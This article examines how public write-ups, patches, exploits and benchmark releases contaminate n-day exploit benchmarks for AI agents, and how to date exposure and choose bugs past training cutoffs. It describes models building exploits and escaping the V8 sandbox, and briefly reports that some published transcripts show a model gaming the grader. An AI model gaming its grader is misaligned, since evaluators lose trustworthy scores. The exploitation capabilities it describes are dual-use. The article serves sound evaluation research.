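# Contamination of n-day exploit benchmarks by public write-ups, exploits and bug trackers

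## What n-day exploit benchmarks measure and how public material can distort them

An n-day is a publicly known software vulnerability that the developer has already patched, unlike a zero-day, which has no fix yet. The n stands for the number of days since disclosure. N-days stay useful to attackers because many machines keep running the old version long after the fix comes out.

An n-day exploit benchmark gives an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and test its own code) one of these bugs and a copy of the vulnerable software, and records how far the agent gets in turning the bug into an attack. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, distinguishes this skill from vulnerability discovery, the search for weaknesses in software. The agent in an n-day benchmark starts from a known weakness, so its score does not measure discovery.

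N-days are useful for benchmarks because the patch marks the faulty lines, a grader can run the same input on the old and fixed builds and compare the results, and a test set of fixed bugs puts few people at new risk. The drawback is that much of the information about these bugs is public. Developers publish the patch, often with a test attached, and bug trackers eventually open their discussion threads. Researchers post write-ups explaining a bug or how someone exploited it, and sometimes they post the finished exploit. Some of this material may be in the model's training data, and an agent with a network connection could look up the rest. Contamination occurs when a model gets public solution material through training, search or the task's own files, and its score therefore overstates the ability people take the score to measure.

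### From patch to exploit

A patch is the source code change that removes the bug. Anyone who reads it learns which lines were wrong, but often not how to reach those lines from outside or what an attacker would gain by doing so. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that triggers the bug, typically crashing the software. Many PoCs come from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of generated input until something breaks. Security practitioners call a PoC from a fuzzer a reproducer.

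Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that a PoC shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Primitives come between a PoC and an exploit. They are reusable capabilities gained from a bug, such as reading or writing memory at an address the attacker chooses. An exploit is code that uses the bug, usually through several primitives, to breach security. The most valued outcome in the benchmarks is code execution, where the attacker's own code runs on the target.

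### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover the stages between a proof of concept (PoC) and an exploit. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, Edge and Node.js. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader and includes ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, which covers the Linux and Windows kernels and takes its tasks from CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

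| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | KEX-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 41 V8 bugs | 898 bugs: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | 45 tasks on 40 CVEs: 25 Linux, 20 Windows |
| Agent receives | Description and patch | Description and PoC | Description and patch, plus a PoC in one of two settings |
| Goal | As many as possible of 16 graded capabilities, up to code execution | Code execution through the given bug | One named primitive |
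| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | Two hours | 200 tool calls on Linux, 300 on Windows |

Browser engines and kernels are hard targets to exploit. A browser engine has to run code from any website its user opens, so its developers assume hostile input and build in layers of defence. Wang and colleagues list what makes a kernel, the core of an operating system, difficult to attack: other processes disturb the memory layout, many bugs depend on timing the attacker cannot fully control, and a crash leaves little feedback to learn from.

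Two defences matter for interpreting the scores. Address space layout randomization (ASLR, or KASLR in the kernel) randomizes where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker cannot know their addresses in advance. The V8 heap sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, so corrupting one of them does not by itself give an attacker access to the rest of the process.

With V8's standard defences active, Lee and Brumley ran nine models three times on each bug and credited a model with a capability if any of its three runs reached it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the other eight models did so in the main set-up, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on one bug inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The figure of 21 out of 41 that is also cited for Mythos Preview comes from Cheng and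 colleagues, who add a second batch of runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. In that batch alone, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 bugs.

The 16 grades capture much that a crash count misses. Claude Opus 4.7 built primitives inside the sandbox on 12 of the bugs and escaped the sandbox on none. A crash count would show only that it triggered 24 bugs against 37 for Mythos Preview, which looks like a moderate gap.

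In ExploitGym, which calls its PoCs "proofs of vulnerability", Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 with the defences off. When Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

The best pairing in KEX-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code tool, solved 15 of 45 tasks without a PoC and 31 with one. Jang and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so these scores don't show what the strongest models can do. The comparison is about the closest the three papers come to an experiment on the effect of public material, because the tasks and the agent stay the same and only the PoC is added. Each task was run only once, and chance affects the results (five repeats with GPT-5.4 on the 25 Linux tasks, with the PoC supplied, produced between 8 and 13 successes).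 But the combined success rate for all eleven pairings of agent and model also rose, from 7.5% to 22.8%. If a model could recall a PoC that was withheld, its score without the PoC would probably already include some of that gain.

Scores have changed since the papers came out. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that, on the ExploitBench leaderboard in May 2026, Mythos Preview with prompting averaged 9.90 of 16 capabilities and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. OpenAI has since described its GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's comparison table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5%, Mythos Preview at 74.2% and the later Claude Mythos 5 at 78%.

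These percentages do not match the leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, its main metric is the average fraction of the capabilities that an agent reaches across runs, and 9.90 out of 16 is 62%. OpenAI's table must use a different count or set-up. The same caution applies to the 33.7% that Penligent gives for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which comes from a longer run configuration, whereas Mythos Preview's 157 successes (17.5%) came in two hours.

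### Three routes into a score

Test builders have the least control over contamination through training data. A model developer gathers text up to some date, and for a bug from 2024 that text may include everything from the patch to a working exploit. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own benchmark and describe neither of its settings as decontaminated. For V8, Google's v8CTF programme adds a cash incentive to produce exploits. It pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a bug in the deployed version, including n-days, and Lee and Brumley report that each of their 41 bugs carries that bounty.

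The benchmarks themselves add to the public material. Lee and Brumley published their code, containers and the transcripts of all runs by publicly available models, presumably including the run in which GPT-5.5 reached code execution. A model trained later may have those transcripts in its training data. If a newer model beats an older one on the same 41 bugs, part of the improvement could therefore come from greater exposure to such material, and readers cannot tell how much from the two scores alone.

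Wang and colleagues are less worried about contamination in ExploitGym because nobody has a working exploit for every task and "complete solutions are not broadly available". That is plausible for the fuzzer-found bugs that make up much of the set. It cannot be right for the kernel tasks from kernelCTF, Google's exploit programme for the Linux kernel, because each entry comes with a finished exploit and a detailed write-up. The other kernel tasks come from syzbot, Google's automated kernel fuzzing service, whose reports include a reproducer. In the paper's main results, both sources are combined into one kernel count. This matters because Wang and colleagues treat success on kernel tasks as an especially strong sign of advanced capability, and some of those tasks are among the most thoroughly documented in the benchmark.

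The second route is live search, in which an agent with open internet access looks up the bug's identifier during the test and downloads a write-up. Wang and colleagues send each agent's traffic through a proxy that allows little beyond software packages and build tools, partly to prevent this. Jang and colleagues disable the agents' built-in web search. A tester who logs the traffic can check afterwards what an agent fetched, but has no comparable way to check training data that the developer keeps private.

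The task's own files can also contain part of the answer. ExploitBench withholds the PoC and supplies the patch, but Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many patches include a test that triggers a basic capability. They considered removing these tests but decided to keep each commit whole. ExploitGym shows how close such a test can be to a PoC. Google keeps its fuzzer's crashing inputs for V8 private, so Wang and colleagues recovered PoCs for the fuzzer-found V8 bugs from the tests that shipped with the patches. The agent therefore probably has what is effectively a PoC for some of the 41 bugs in ExploitBench. This mostly affects the lowest grades, which cover reaching and triggering the bug, so Lee and Brumley base their headline result on the grades above those.

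### Memorization and technique recall

A model can draw on public material in two ways. Memorization is recall of facts or code about a particular bug, such as its cause, the input that triggers it, or the steps of a published exploit. Technique recall is the use of general exploitation methods learned from public material about other bugs. Only memorization requires public material about the tested bug, so a model that relies on technique recall should do about as well on a similar bug that nobody has written up.

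In ExploitGym, some agents escaped the V8 sandbox using known, general methods, for which Wang and colleagues cite a security company's blog post and a code repository, both from 2024. Such methods can work for many bugs, so an agent's use of one does not show that the model remembered the specific bug it was given.

Lee and Brumley concluded that they had observed technique recall. In the more reliable runs, the agent read the patch, worked out which part of the engine it affected and built primitives from there, much as a human researcher would. They claim that their grader gives no credit for memorization, not that they have ruled it out. It is safest to read that claim as being about exploits copied with their old memory addresses.

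The transcripts are weaker evidence than they first appear, because an agent that remembered a write-up would still have the patch and would still read it. The instructions at the start of every run also tell the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore whatever it thinks it knows about a CVE. This may make the model mention what it remembers less often without removing the knowledge, so a lack of visible recall is roughly what one would expect whether or not the model remembered a write-up.

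Two individual cases show more clearly that Mythos Preview can go beyond the public record. For CVE-2023-6702, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview produced one that worked almost every time, using a technique that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. According to Lee, as quoted by Cheng and colleagues, nothing public described that technique for this bug. The model may have known the older exploits and started from them, but it cannot have copied the new part. For CVE-2024-0519, The Decoder reports, citing Lee, that human researchers had failed to reproduce the bug for over a year. Without a working public solution, the model would have had little to memorize. However, these two bugs were chosen for being striking, so they cannot show how many of the other successes depended at least partly on memory.

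How much contamination matters depends on what someone concludes from the score. If a model rebuilds a published exploit from memory, the result shows that it can help attack machines still running the vulnerable version, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do with a bug that has no write-up.

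## Listing what is public about each bug and since when

To judge whether a model could have memorized a bug's solution, a test builder needs to list what is public about the bug and when each item became public. One disclosure date per bug is not enough, because the patch for a browser bug may come out within days of the report, while a working exploit may follow months or years later, or never.

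### What the public sources contain

The first public item about a browser bug is usually the fix. V8's developers work in a public repository, so outsiders can read a change as soon as it lands, sometimes before Chrome users receive the update. If the change includes a regression test, a small program that checks that the bug stays fixed, outsiders also get an input that reaches the faulty code.

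People can read a fix without knowing which CVE it belongs to. In *CVE-2024-0519*, Egbejule recounts spending a week on the wrong V8 commit because its bug number looked like the right one. The right commit turned up in a GitHub issue for Cromite, a privacy-focused fork of Chromium. The issue listed the CVE, the bug number and the commit together. A model may likewise have seen a patch in training without anything connecting it to the CVE number in the prompt. A careful record therefore includes a separate date for when the link between the patch and the CVE became public.

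Bug trackers hold more than the repository does. A thread may contain the original report, a PoC, the developers' diagnosis and sometimes a discussion of what an attacker could do with the bug. Google (in the Chromium issue tracker) and Mozilla (in Bugzilla) keep security reports closed at first so that users have time to update. Chromium has usually opened an entry about 14 weeks after the fix, but the entry for CVE-2024-0519 was still closed when Egbejule wrote about it, some two years after the fix. The dates inside a thread show when people wrote the comments, not when outsiders could first read them.

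Google's fuzzer ClusterFuzz files its crashes on the Chromium tracker. Its V8 inputs stay private, but the regression tests reveal much of the same information once the patch is out. For V8 bugs that people reported, Wang and colleagues kept only those with an attachment that could serve as a PoC. They started with 403 candidates from ClusterFuzz and human reports and ended with 185 that they could reproduce. Every V8 task in ExploitGym therefore has a public trigger, either in a regression test or on the tracker.

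Syzbot, by contrast, posts its reports on Linux kernel bugs publicly, usually before anyone has written a fix, so a reproducer can be older than the patch. The reports that Wang and colleagues used also came with a ready-built kernel, its configuration, and the vulnerable and patched commits. That is nearly everything someone needs to trigger the bug, but it doesn't include an exploit.

Complete solutions are most likely to turn up in Google's two exploit programmes, kernelCTF and v8CTF. A kernelCTF entry contains the exploit, its write-up, a description of the bug and a spreadsheet with references to the patch. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (Lee and Yun, 2024) lists the conditions for v8CTF as a success rate above 80% and an average running time under five minutes, so a valid submission is a dependable exploit. (This is Haein Lee of the Korean university KAIST, not Seunghyun Lee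 of ExploitBench.) The date to record is when the code became public, which may be well after its author claimed the reward.

Their own submission, the second valid one in the programme's history, used CVE-2023-6702, and they presented it at TyphoonCon in 2024. KAIST Hacking Lab's *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024), the abstract of the talk, gives a success rate of nearly 100%. This makes the contrast that Cheng and colleagues draw between Mythos Preview's nearly deterministic exploit and the probabilistic public ones less clear. Both descriptions of the human exploit can be right if it depends on chance but almost always succeeds. In that case, the reliability of the model's exploit is weak evidence of originality, and the case for originality rests on the exploit's technique.

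A builder should check every date individually. Lee and Brumley state that all 41 ExploitBench bugs were reported in 2024 or later, but the bugs they analysed include CVE-2023-6702, which has a 2023 number.

Security companies also publish exploits for bugs they did not find. Theori's blog post *Chaining N-days to Compromise All* (17 March 2024) explains an exploit for a V8 bug from 2023. Exploits used in contests are also published, after a shorter delay. At Pwn2Own, researchers win prizes for breaking into current software, and the organisers pass the bugs to the vendors. Bochin, Yan and Qu (2024) used a V8 exploit chain at Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024 and disclosed it in full at Black Hat USA the same year, in *Let the Cache Cache and Let the WebAssembly Assemble*.

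Even prominent bugs can lack a public analysis of their cause. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, maintains a list of zero-days that attackers have used. In late 2025, Egbejule searched the list and found seven V8 bugs from 2024 that still had no such analysis.

Mailing lists and exploit repositories are the least orderly part of the record. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux exploit from December 2016 that its author announced on the oss-security mailing list and that also appears in someone else's GitHub collection of kernel exploits. They cite it for a method that agents in ExploitGym used against other kernel bugs, so here the old exploit is evidence of technique recall. A benchmark builder can date material about a particular bug, but dating general methods is close to hopeless because many are older than any current model.

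### Grading and dating exposure

The items on the list differ in how much of the solution they contain. Five exposure levels are enough for most bugs.

| Exposure level | What is public | Usual source | Date to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | The fix, perhaps with a one-line advisory | Source repository, release notes | When the fix first landed in a public branch |
| Trigger | A regression test, reproducer or other PoC | Patch, syzbot, opened tracker entry | When outsiders could first download it |
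| Explanation | An account of the cause and of what an attacker might gain | Tracker thread, blog post, talk | First publication, with a separate date for important additions |
| Partial exploit | Working primitives, or an exploit for another version, processor or set of defences | Talk, repository, benchmark transcripts | First publication of the code or of steps detailed enough to rebuild it |
| Working exploit | Code that reaches the benchmark's goal on the tested build | kernelCTF entry, repository, contest write-up | As for a partial exploit |

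Bugs don't always pass through these levels in order. CVE-2024-0519, for example, has a long public explanation but no public trigger. The record should therefore include a date for each level, not just the highest one reached.

A commit has a timestamp, but for V8 the builder should look for the first public copy of a fix, because developers often land it on the main branch and then copy it into the branch that ships. A talk's content became public no later than the conference date. Blog posts are harder to date because authors edit them and some give no date. For these, the date of an archived copy is an upper limit, and the builder should record it as one. How much was public about the bug matters as of the tested model's cutoff for material that leaked through training, and as of the day of the run for live search.

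A high exposure level threatens a score only when the public material includes something the task doesn't supply. ExploitGym gives every agent a PoC, so a model gains nothing from remembering a public reproducer. ExploitBench gives every agent the patch but no separate PoC, so remembering a trigger could help a model with the lower grades. Remembering the patch adds nothing there, but ExploitGym doesn't provide patches by default, so a model that remembers one has information the task is meant to withhold.

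Whether a bug belongs at the top level also depends on the exact build. According to Bugcrowd, the security company where ExploitBench co-author David Brumley works, Mythos Preview wrote the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 on x86-64, the usual processor type in PCs. If an exploit for another processor type had already been public, the bug would have belonged under "partial exploit" and the model would still have had real work to do.

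New defences can also make a published exploit less useful. According to the abstract of *Let the Cache Cache and Let the WebAssembly Assemble*, the version of the V8 sandbox in Chrome 123 broke every publicly disclosed method of escaping it. An exploit from before that release might still reach the primitives inside the sandbox of a newer build, but it would not escape the sandbox.

This protects only some tasks. ExploitBench uses a build from just before each fix, so the older escapes may still work for bugs fixed before Chrome 123. New escapes also appeared quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 repository with one that worked in the v8CTF rounds for Chrome 122 and 123.

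### CVE-2024-2887: a contest bug with an early write-up

CVE-2024-2887 is a type confusion bug in V8's WebAssembly code, in which the engine treats data of one type as another. It is the only bug in the ExploitBench paper on which a publicly deployed model, GPT-5.5, reached code execution. A later leaderboard, reported by The Decoder, lists two such bugs for GPT-5.5. What the paper shows about public models therefore depends a good deal on whether GPT-5.5 could have learned the solution in training.

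GPT-5.5 very probably could have seen a write-up of this bug in training. Manfred Paul used the bug at Pwn2Own Vancouver in March 2024, and the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, published his write-up that May. Lee and Brumley give no training cutoff for GPT-5.5, but the snapshot that Wang and colleagues tested dates from 23 April 2026, almost two years later. Its training data would have to be unusually old to stop before the write-up. For GPT-5.5, this bug belongs at least at "explanation", and higher if the published steps also work on ExploitBench's build.

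The results are consistent with either recall or skill. GPT-5.5 reached code execution in one of its runs inside Codex, after 165 turns and at a cost of $17.80. In the main set-up, one of its runs had already achieved every other capability on this bug. Mythos Preview reached code execution in all three of its runs, with a median of 118 turns. These turn counts don't rule out recall, because an agent that remembered the outline of an exploit would still have a lot of work to do to satisfy ExploitBench's own checks on a particular build.

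Seven other public models attempted the same bug, and the write-up was presumably old enough for most of them to have seen it too. None reached code execution. A published write-up was clearly not enough, although GPT-5.5 may have needed it.

Lee and Brumley offer an explanation that doesn't involve the write-up. WebAssembly type confusions were easier for the public models in general, because the type system is small and the path from such a bug to a primitive inside the sandbox is short and documented. That could well be the main reason GPT-5.5 succeeded, but a single bug that is both unusually tractable and unusually well documented can't separate the effects of tractability and documentation. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 could exploit one well-documented V8 bug, but gives little reason to expect the same on an undocumented one.

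### CVE-2024-0519: a patch and scattered clues

An anonymous reporter told Google about CVE-2024-0519 on 11 January 2024. Google released the fix on 16 January, when attackers were already using the bug. On 17 January CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 7 February to update.

Despite that urgency, very little technical information came out. Chrome's advisory had one line on the bug. The fix removed 292 lines of code and put nothing in their place, and V8's developers added no JavaScript test for it, so the patch did not come with a trigger. Egbejule pieced together the rest from scraps:

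- a researcher known as mistymntncop had posted notes that traced the affected code, and a tweet that matched the CVE to its newer bug number;
- an unofficial copy of a V8 exploit tracker that Google maintains internally had a short description of the fault;
- the Cromite issue identified the commit.

Cheng and colleagues name a "V8 Exploit Tracker" as the source of all 41 ExploitBench bugs. If this is the same list, short descriptions of the other 40 may have circulated as well.

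This record supports Seunghyun Lee's claim that people had failed to reproduce the bug for over a year. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026) reposts a statement, apparently Lee's own, that the bug has "no public report nor a working PoC whatsoever in the public domain". Egbejule's experience independently supports the claim. Egbejule confirmed the underlying fault in the old version of V8 with a purpose-built C++ test, but could not trigger it from JavaScript, as an attack through a web page requires, despite nine strategies and about 53 million attempts in Chrome's page-rendering process.

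For the period before 2026, this bug should be listed as "patch only", with fragments of an explanation. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch and a description, so the fragments would have added little. Bugcrowd cites the bug as evidence that Mythos Preview does more than memorize, and the argument is good for this bug. The one obvious gap is that the attackers had a working exploit in January 2024. No copy is public, and there is no sign that one reached a training set, but a list of public material would not show it if one had.

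The Decoder reports that ExploitBench includes other vulnerabilities that, like CVE-2024-0519, have no public exploit or bug report. A label on each bug stating what is public about it would have let readers compare Mythos Preview's 18 successes with the public record.

The entry will also not stay at "patch only", because Egbejule's post explains the cause at length. A model whose training data include the post has an explanation that Mythos Preview did not have.

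### Does the lack of known exploits protect ExploitGym?

Wang and colleagues' argument about missing exploits holds fairly well for tasks from syzbot. The reproducer is public, but the agent receives it anyway, and a syzbot report contains no exploit that a model could have memorized. Somebody may still have published an exploit for the same bug elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe how they merged duplicate syzbot reports, but they do not describe a search for outside exploits. A benchmark builder would have to search for them before recording such a bug as "trigger".

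Each bug in the kernelCTF tasks already had a published working exploit. Wang and colleagues reduced each exploit to a minimal PoC and derived the task description from the write-up, with the exploitation details removed. This keeps the solution out of the task's files, but it doesn't help if a model was trained on the original exploit.

A more general weakness of the argument is that it concerns the share of all tasks that have a public solution, while a score counts only the tasks that a model solved. Mythos Preview failed on more than 80% of the 898 tasks, so public solutions to just 157 tasks could in principle account for its whole score, even if the rest had none. This extreme case is unlikely, but the observation that most tasks lack a public solution doesn't rule out this case or milder ones.

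This matters most for the kernel results. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel bugs and Mythos Preview exploited 12. The paper does not give the number of tasks from kernelCTF, so anywhere from a few to all of these successes may have been on bugs with public exploits. The other five models had only two kernel successes between them, so public exploits do not make the tasks easy. But they could still have allowed a model to succeed if it had memorized them and was capable enough to use them.

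Reporting the kernel counts separately for kernelCTF and syzbot would help, and Wang and colleagues must have the data, but the result would not be conclusive. Every kernelCTF bug is exploitable, because someone has exploited it, while some syzbot bugs may not be. Even a model with no memory of the kernelCTF tasks would therefore probably have more successes on them than on the syzbot tasks.

On the V8 tasks, agents did better on bugs that people had reported than on those from ClusterFuzz. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater severity of human-reported bugs. That is plausible, but human reports also tend to have more public discussion, which would raise success rates too.

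### Benchmark releases as a new source

A benchmark can itself add a lot to the public record on its bugs. Lee and Brumley published their transcripts through ExploitBench's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The dataset's description, as mirrored on AlphaNeural, lists full transcripts, logs of every tool call and the grading. The transcripts cover both successful and failed runs, including some in which the model gamed the grader.

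The failed runs matter because a run can solve much of the problem without reaching code execution. In the runs with extra prompting, GPT-5.5 triggered 32 of the 41 bugs and built at least one primitive inside the sandbox on 22. (Bugcrowd announced that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half of the bugs, but going by the paper's counts, that seems to be the share on which it built primitives inside the sandbox.) The scripts behind these results should be in the published transcripts. If so, the release alone moved at least 32 bugs to "trigger" or higher and at least 22 to "partial exploit", if they weren't there already. The public release does not include the transcripts of Mythos Preview, which would have revealed far more.

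Models can also be exposed to the bugs through the containers themselves. Lee and Brumley recommend their grader as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. They point out that developers can use the same environments for training and evaluation, and they do not set aside any bugs for evaluation alone. A model trained this way could learn to solve a particular bug even if no one had ever published a solution.

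AI developers also buy such training material. Bugcrowd builds reinforcement learning environments for leading AI labs and says it bases them on real open-source vulnerabilities and exploits. Nothing in its description suggests that the 41 ExploitBench bugs are among them. Outsiders cannot see what a lab has bought, so a list of public material gives only a minimum for a model's exposure, and only the model's developer can disclose what else the model was trained on.

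ExploitGym also adds new material. Some bugs in ordinary programs had no known input that triggered them, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each and then checked the results by hand. They also made minimal PoCs from kernelCTF exploits. Anyone who obtains these tasks gets triggers and PoCs that did not previously exist.

*ExploitBench Complete Answers*, an unofficial Hugging Face dataset by shirman, claims to contain full answers to all 41 tasks. Its page warns that exposing a model to them could invalidate the model's evaluation. The page gives no grading results, so the claim is unproven, but a builder could test it by running the answers through ExploitBench's public grader. Until someone does, the cautious entry for every ExploitBench bug, including CVE-2024-0519, is "possibly a working exploit". The page showed only 23 downloads in a month, but one copy in a training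 set is enough to expose a model to the answers.

For ExploitBench, a builder has to record the date of Lee and Brumley's paper, 15 May 2026, next to the dates of the individual bugs. If a model's training data extend past that day, the old exposure levels no longer apply to it, and the builder has to grade all 41 bugs again.

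## Choosing bugs disclosed after the model's training cutoff

The most direct protection against memorization is to test each model on bugs about which nothing was public before its training cutoff, because a model cannot have memorized a write-up published after its developer gathered the training data. If the dates are right, the benchmark's builder does not have to work out how much of a solution the model saw in public sources. The builder still has to block live search, because the agent could look up a solution during the test.

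The benchmark builder looks up the training cutoff of the exact model version, decides which of a bug's dates to compare with it, and leaves a margin for later training. The builder repeats these steps for each new model.

### Finding the cutoff and leaving a margin

Developers often, but not always, state a cutoff in a model's documentation. The Chinese company Z.ai did not disclose one for its GLM-5.3 model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Some developers may give two dates, one up to which the model's knowledge is reliable and a later one for its newest training data. The benchmark's builder needs the later date, because the training data may include a blog post about one of the benchmark's bugs even if it contains little else from the last few months before that date.

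A stated cutoff usually describes pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then train the model further on example answers, human ratings and practice tasks, any of which can be newer than the cutoff. A benchmark can allow for this by leaving a margin between the cutoff and the earliest disclosure date it accepts, but the margin has no established length. A few months is a guess that only the developer can check.

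Counting only bugs disclosed after the model's release date is stricter than using its training cutoff and requires less trust in the developer. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cannot contain anything published after the developer fixed them. If a tester downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are publicly available), that copy cannot have learned from any bug disclosure published after that day. With a hosted model, the tester has to rely on dated versions, such as the GPT-5.4 version of 5 March 2026 that Wang and colleagues used, and trust the company not to change the model under the same name. Testers also have to wait, because no bug qualifies on launch day and a usable set may take months to build up.

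### Which date counts for a bug

A bug has several dates, and each one rules out less than people may assume.

| Event after the cutoff | What the model cannot have learned from public sources | What it may still have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the bug | Anything about this bug, unless someone else had already described it | General methods and similar older bugs |
| The fix lands in a public branch | The patch and its regression test | A report or reproducer that was public before the fix |
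| The vendor opens the tracker entry | The discussion and any PoC attached to it | The patch, its test and outside write-ups |
| Someone publishes a write-up or exploit | That write-up or exploit | Everything that was public earlier |

The safest date to compare with the training cutoff is the earliest one on which anything about the bug was public. For V8 and Firefox, that is usually the day the fix landed, and for syzbot it is the day of the report. A bug reported privately before the cutoff but made public after it is still usable, since a report that only the vendor could read should not have reached anyone's training data.

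The date of the security advisory is easy to find but often wrong for this purpose. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that the median Firefox fix was public for 19 days before the release that delivered it to users. A benchmark builder who used the date of the release or its advisory would count some bugs as disclosed after the cutoff even though their patches were public before it. Windows bugs are simpler to date because Microsoft normally posts the patched files and a short advisory on the same day, the second Tuesday of the month, and has no public source repository where the fix could appear earlier.

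Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested bug discovery for the security company Hacktron in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They scored eight models on 15 patched bugs in Fider, a small web application. Every fix came out after the models' stated cutoffs, so they conclude that no model should have seen the patches, which is the strongest conclusion a stated cutoff can support.

A bug can count as disclosed after the cutoff however long it has been in the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists newly fixed bugs that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. A model's training data probably included the faulty code many times, but nothing that pointed out the fault. The model may still be more familiar with the surrounding code than with code written last month.

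### How quickly fresh bugs age

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 148 came out on 24 February 2026 with fixes for 22 security bugs found in a search with Claude Opus 4.6. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 6 March, describes in detail how Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit for a bug from the same project. That account doesn't change the bug's exposure level for a model with a January 2026 cutoff, but for a model with an April cutoff, it moves the bug from unknown to at least "explanation" on the scale of exposure levels.

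Vendors' usual delays don't reliably predict when bug details will become public. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but in May 2026 it opened a small sample early because of public interest in AI-found bugs. Some of those reports describe what an attacker could gain, including ways to read and write memory. A benchmark builder who assumed the normal delay would have set the disclosure date for these bugs too late.

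Bugs therefore have to leave the fresh set as models with later cutoffs are released, which complicates comparisons between models. If one model has a cutoff in September and another in January, a fair comparison can use only bugs disclosed after January. Giving each model its own fresh set avoids memorization, but the models are then scored on different bugs, and one set may be harder than the other.

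### Anthropic's Firefox and Windows bugs

Xiao and colleagues ran the largest published test on recent bugs, with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. They handled the training cutoff differently in the test's two parts.

The Firefox part uses 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. Fifteen shipped in Firefox 148 and three in Firefox 149, which came out on 24 March 2026. The agent had no internet access. It received the patch without its regression test, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. It ran the engine outside the full browser, so an exploit did not have to escape Firefox's sandbox.

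Each of six models had three attempts to write a PoC for each of the 18 bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 bugs, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. A model with a working PoC for a bug then had three more attempts to turn it into an exploit that ran the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview did so for 8 bugs, Opus 4.8 for 2, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for 1 each.

Xiao and colleagues don't mention training cutoffs for these bugs. Their only rule about dates is that each fix must have been public for at least 90 days. This presumably protects users who update late, but it also makes the bugs older. Most of the fixes probably still became public after the models' cutoffs. According to the Windows part of the study, its bugs, from January and February 2026, came after the cutoffs of every model tested there. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview were used in both tests, so their cutoffs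 should be no later than January. The median time between fix and release was 19 days, so a typical fix in Firefox 148 became public in early February. A fix that waited much longer for its release could still predate a cutoff, and the study doesn't list the 18 dates needed to check.

Another problem is that a Claude model may have found some of the Firefox bugs. Firefox 148 included the 22 fixes that resulted from the work with Opus 4.6, and the study doesn't report whether any of those bugs are among the 15 it used from that release. If some are, Anthropic had reports and transcripts about them before Mozilla fixed them, and public dates don't show when a model's developer first had its own material on a bug. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained later models on those runs. Even without such training, other Claude models may be good at triggering bugs that one Claude model was able to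 find.

For the Windows part, Xiao and colleagues took 21 Windows kernel bugs that let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine. They chose this type because a program can check the result. Since Windows is closed source, they gave the agent the old and new program files, decompiled code from the old version, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's advisory, to match what an attacker has on the day of the patch. In three attempts per bug, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed the kernel with 13 of the bugs, Opus 4.8 with 15 and Mythos Preview with 18. Only Mythos Preview gained full control, on 8 bugs, at a total cost of $15,700. Opus 4.8 built several of the primitives it needed but never combined them into a full exploit.

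These eight successes are the best evidence so far that a model can exploit hard targets without having memorized a solution. The statement about cutoffs comes from the developer, which should know, but it gives no dates that an outsider could check. The task also includes only material released with the patch, so a later write-up could not have reached the agent through training or the task files.

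Fresh bugs also make comparisons between models fairer. If the Firefox fixes came after all the models' cutoffs, the rise from 2 to 14 PoCs is unlikely to come from newer models having read more about the bugs. Newer models could still have learned more about exploitation in general, but that is part of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

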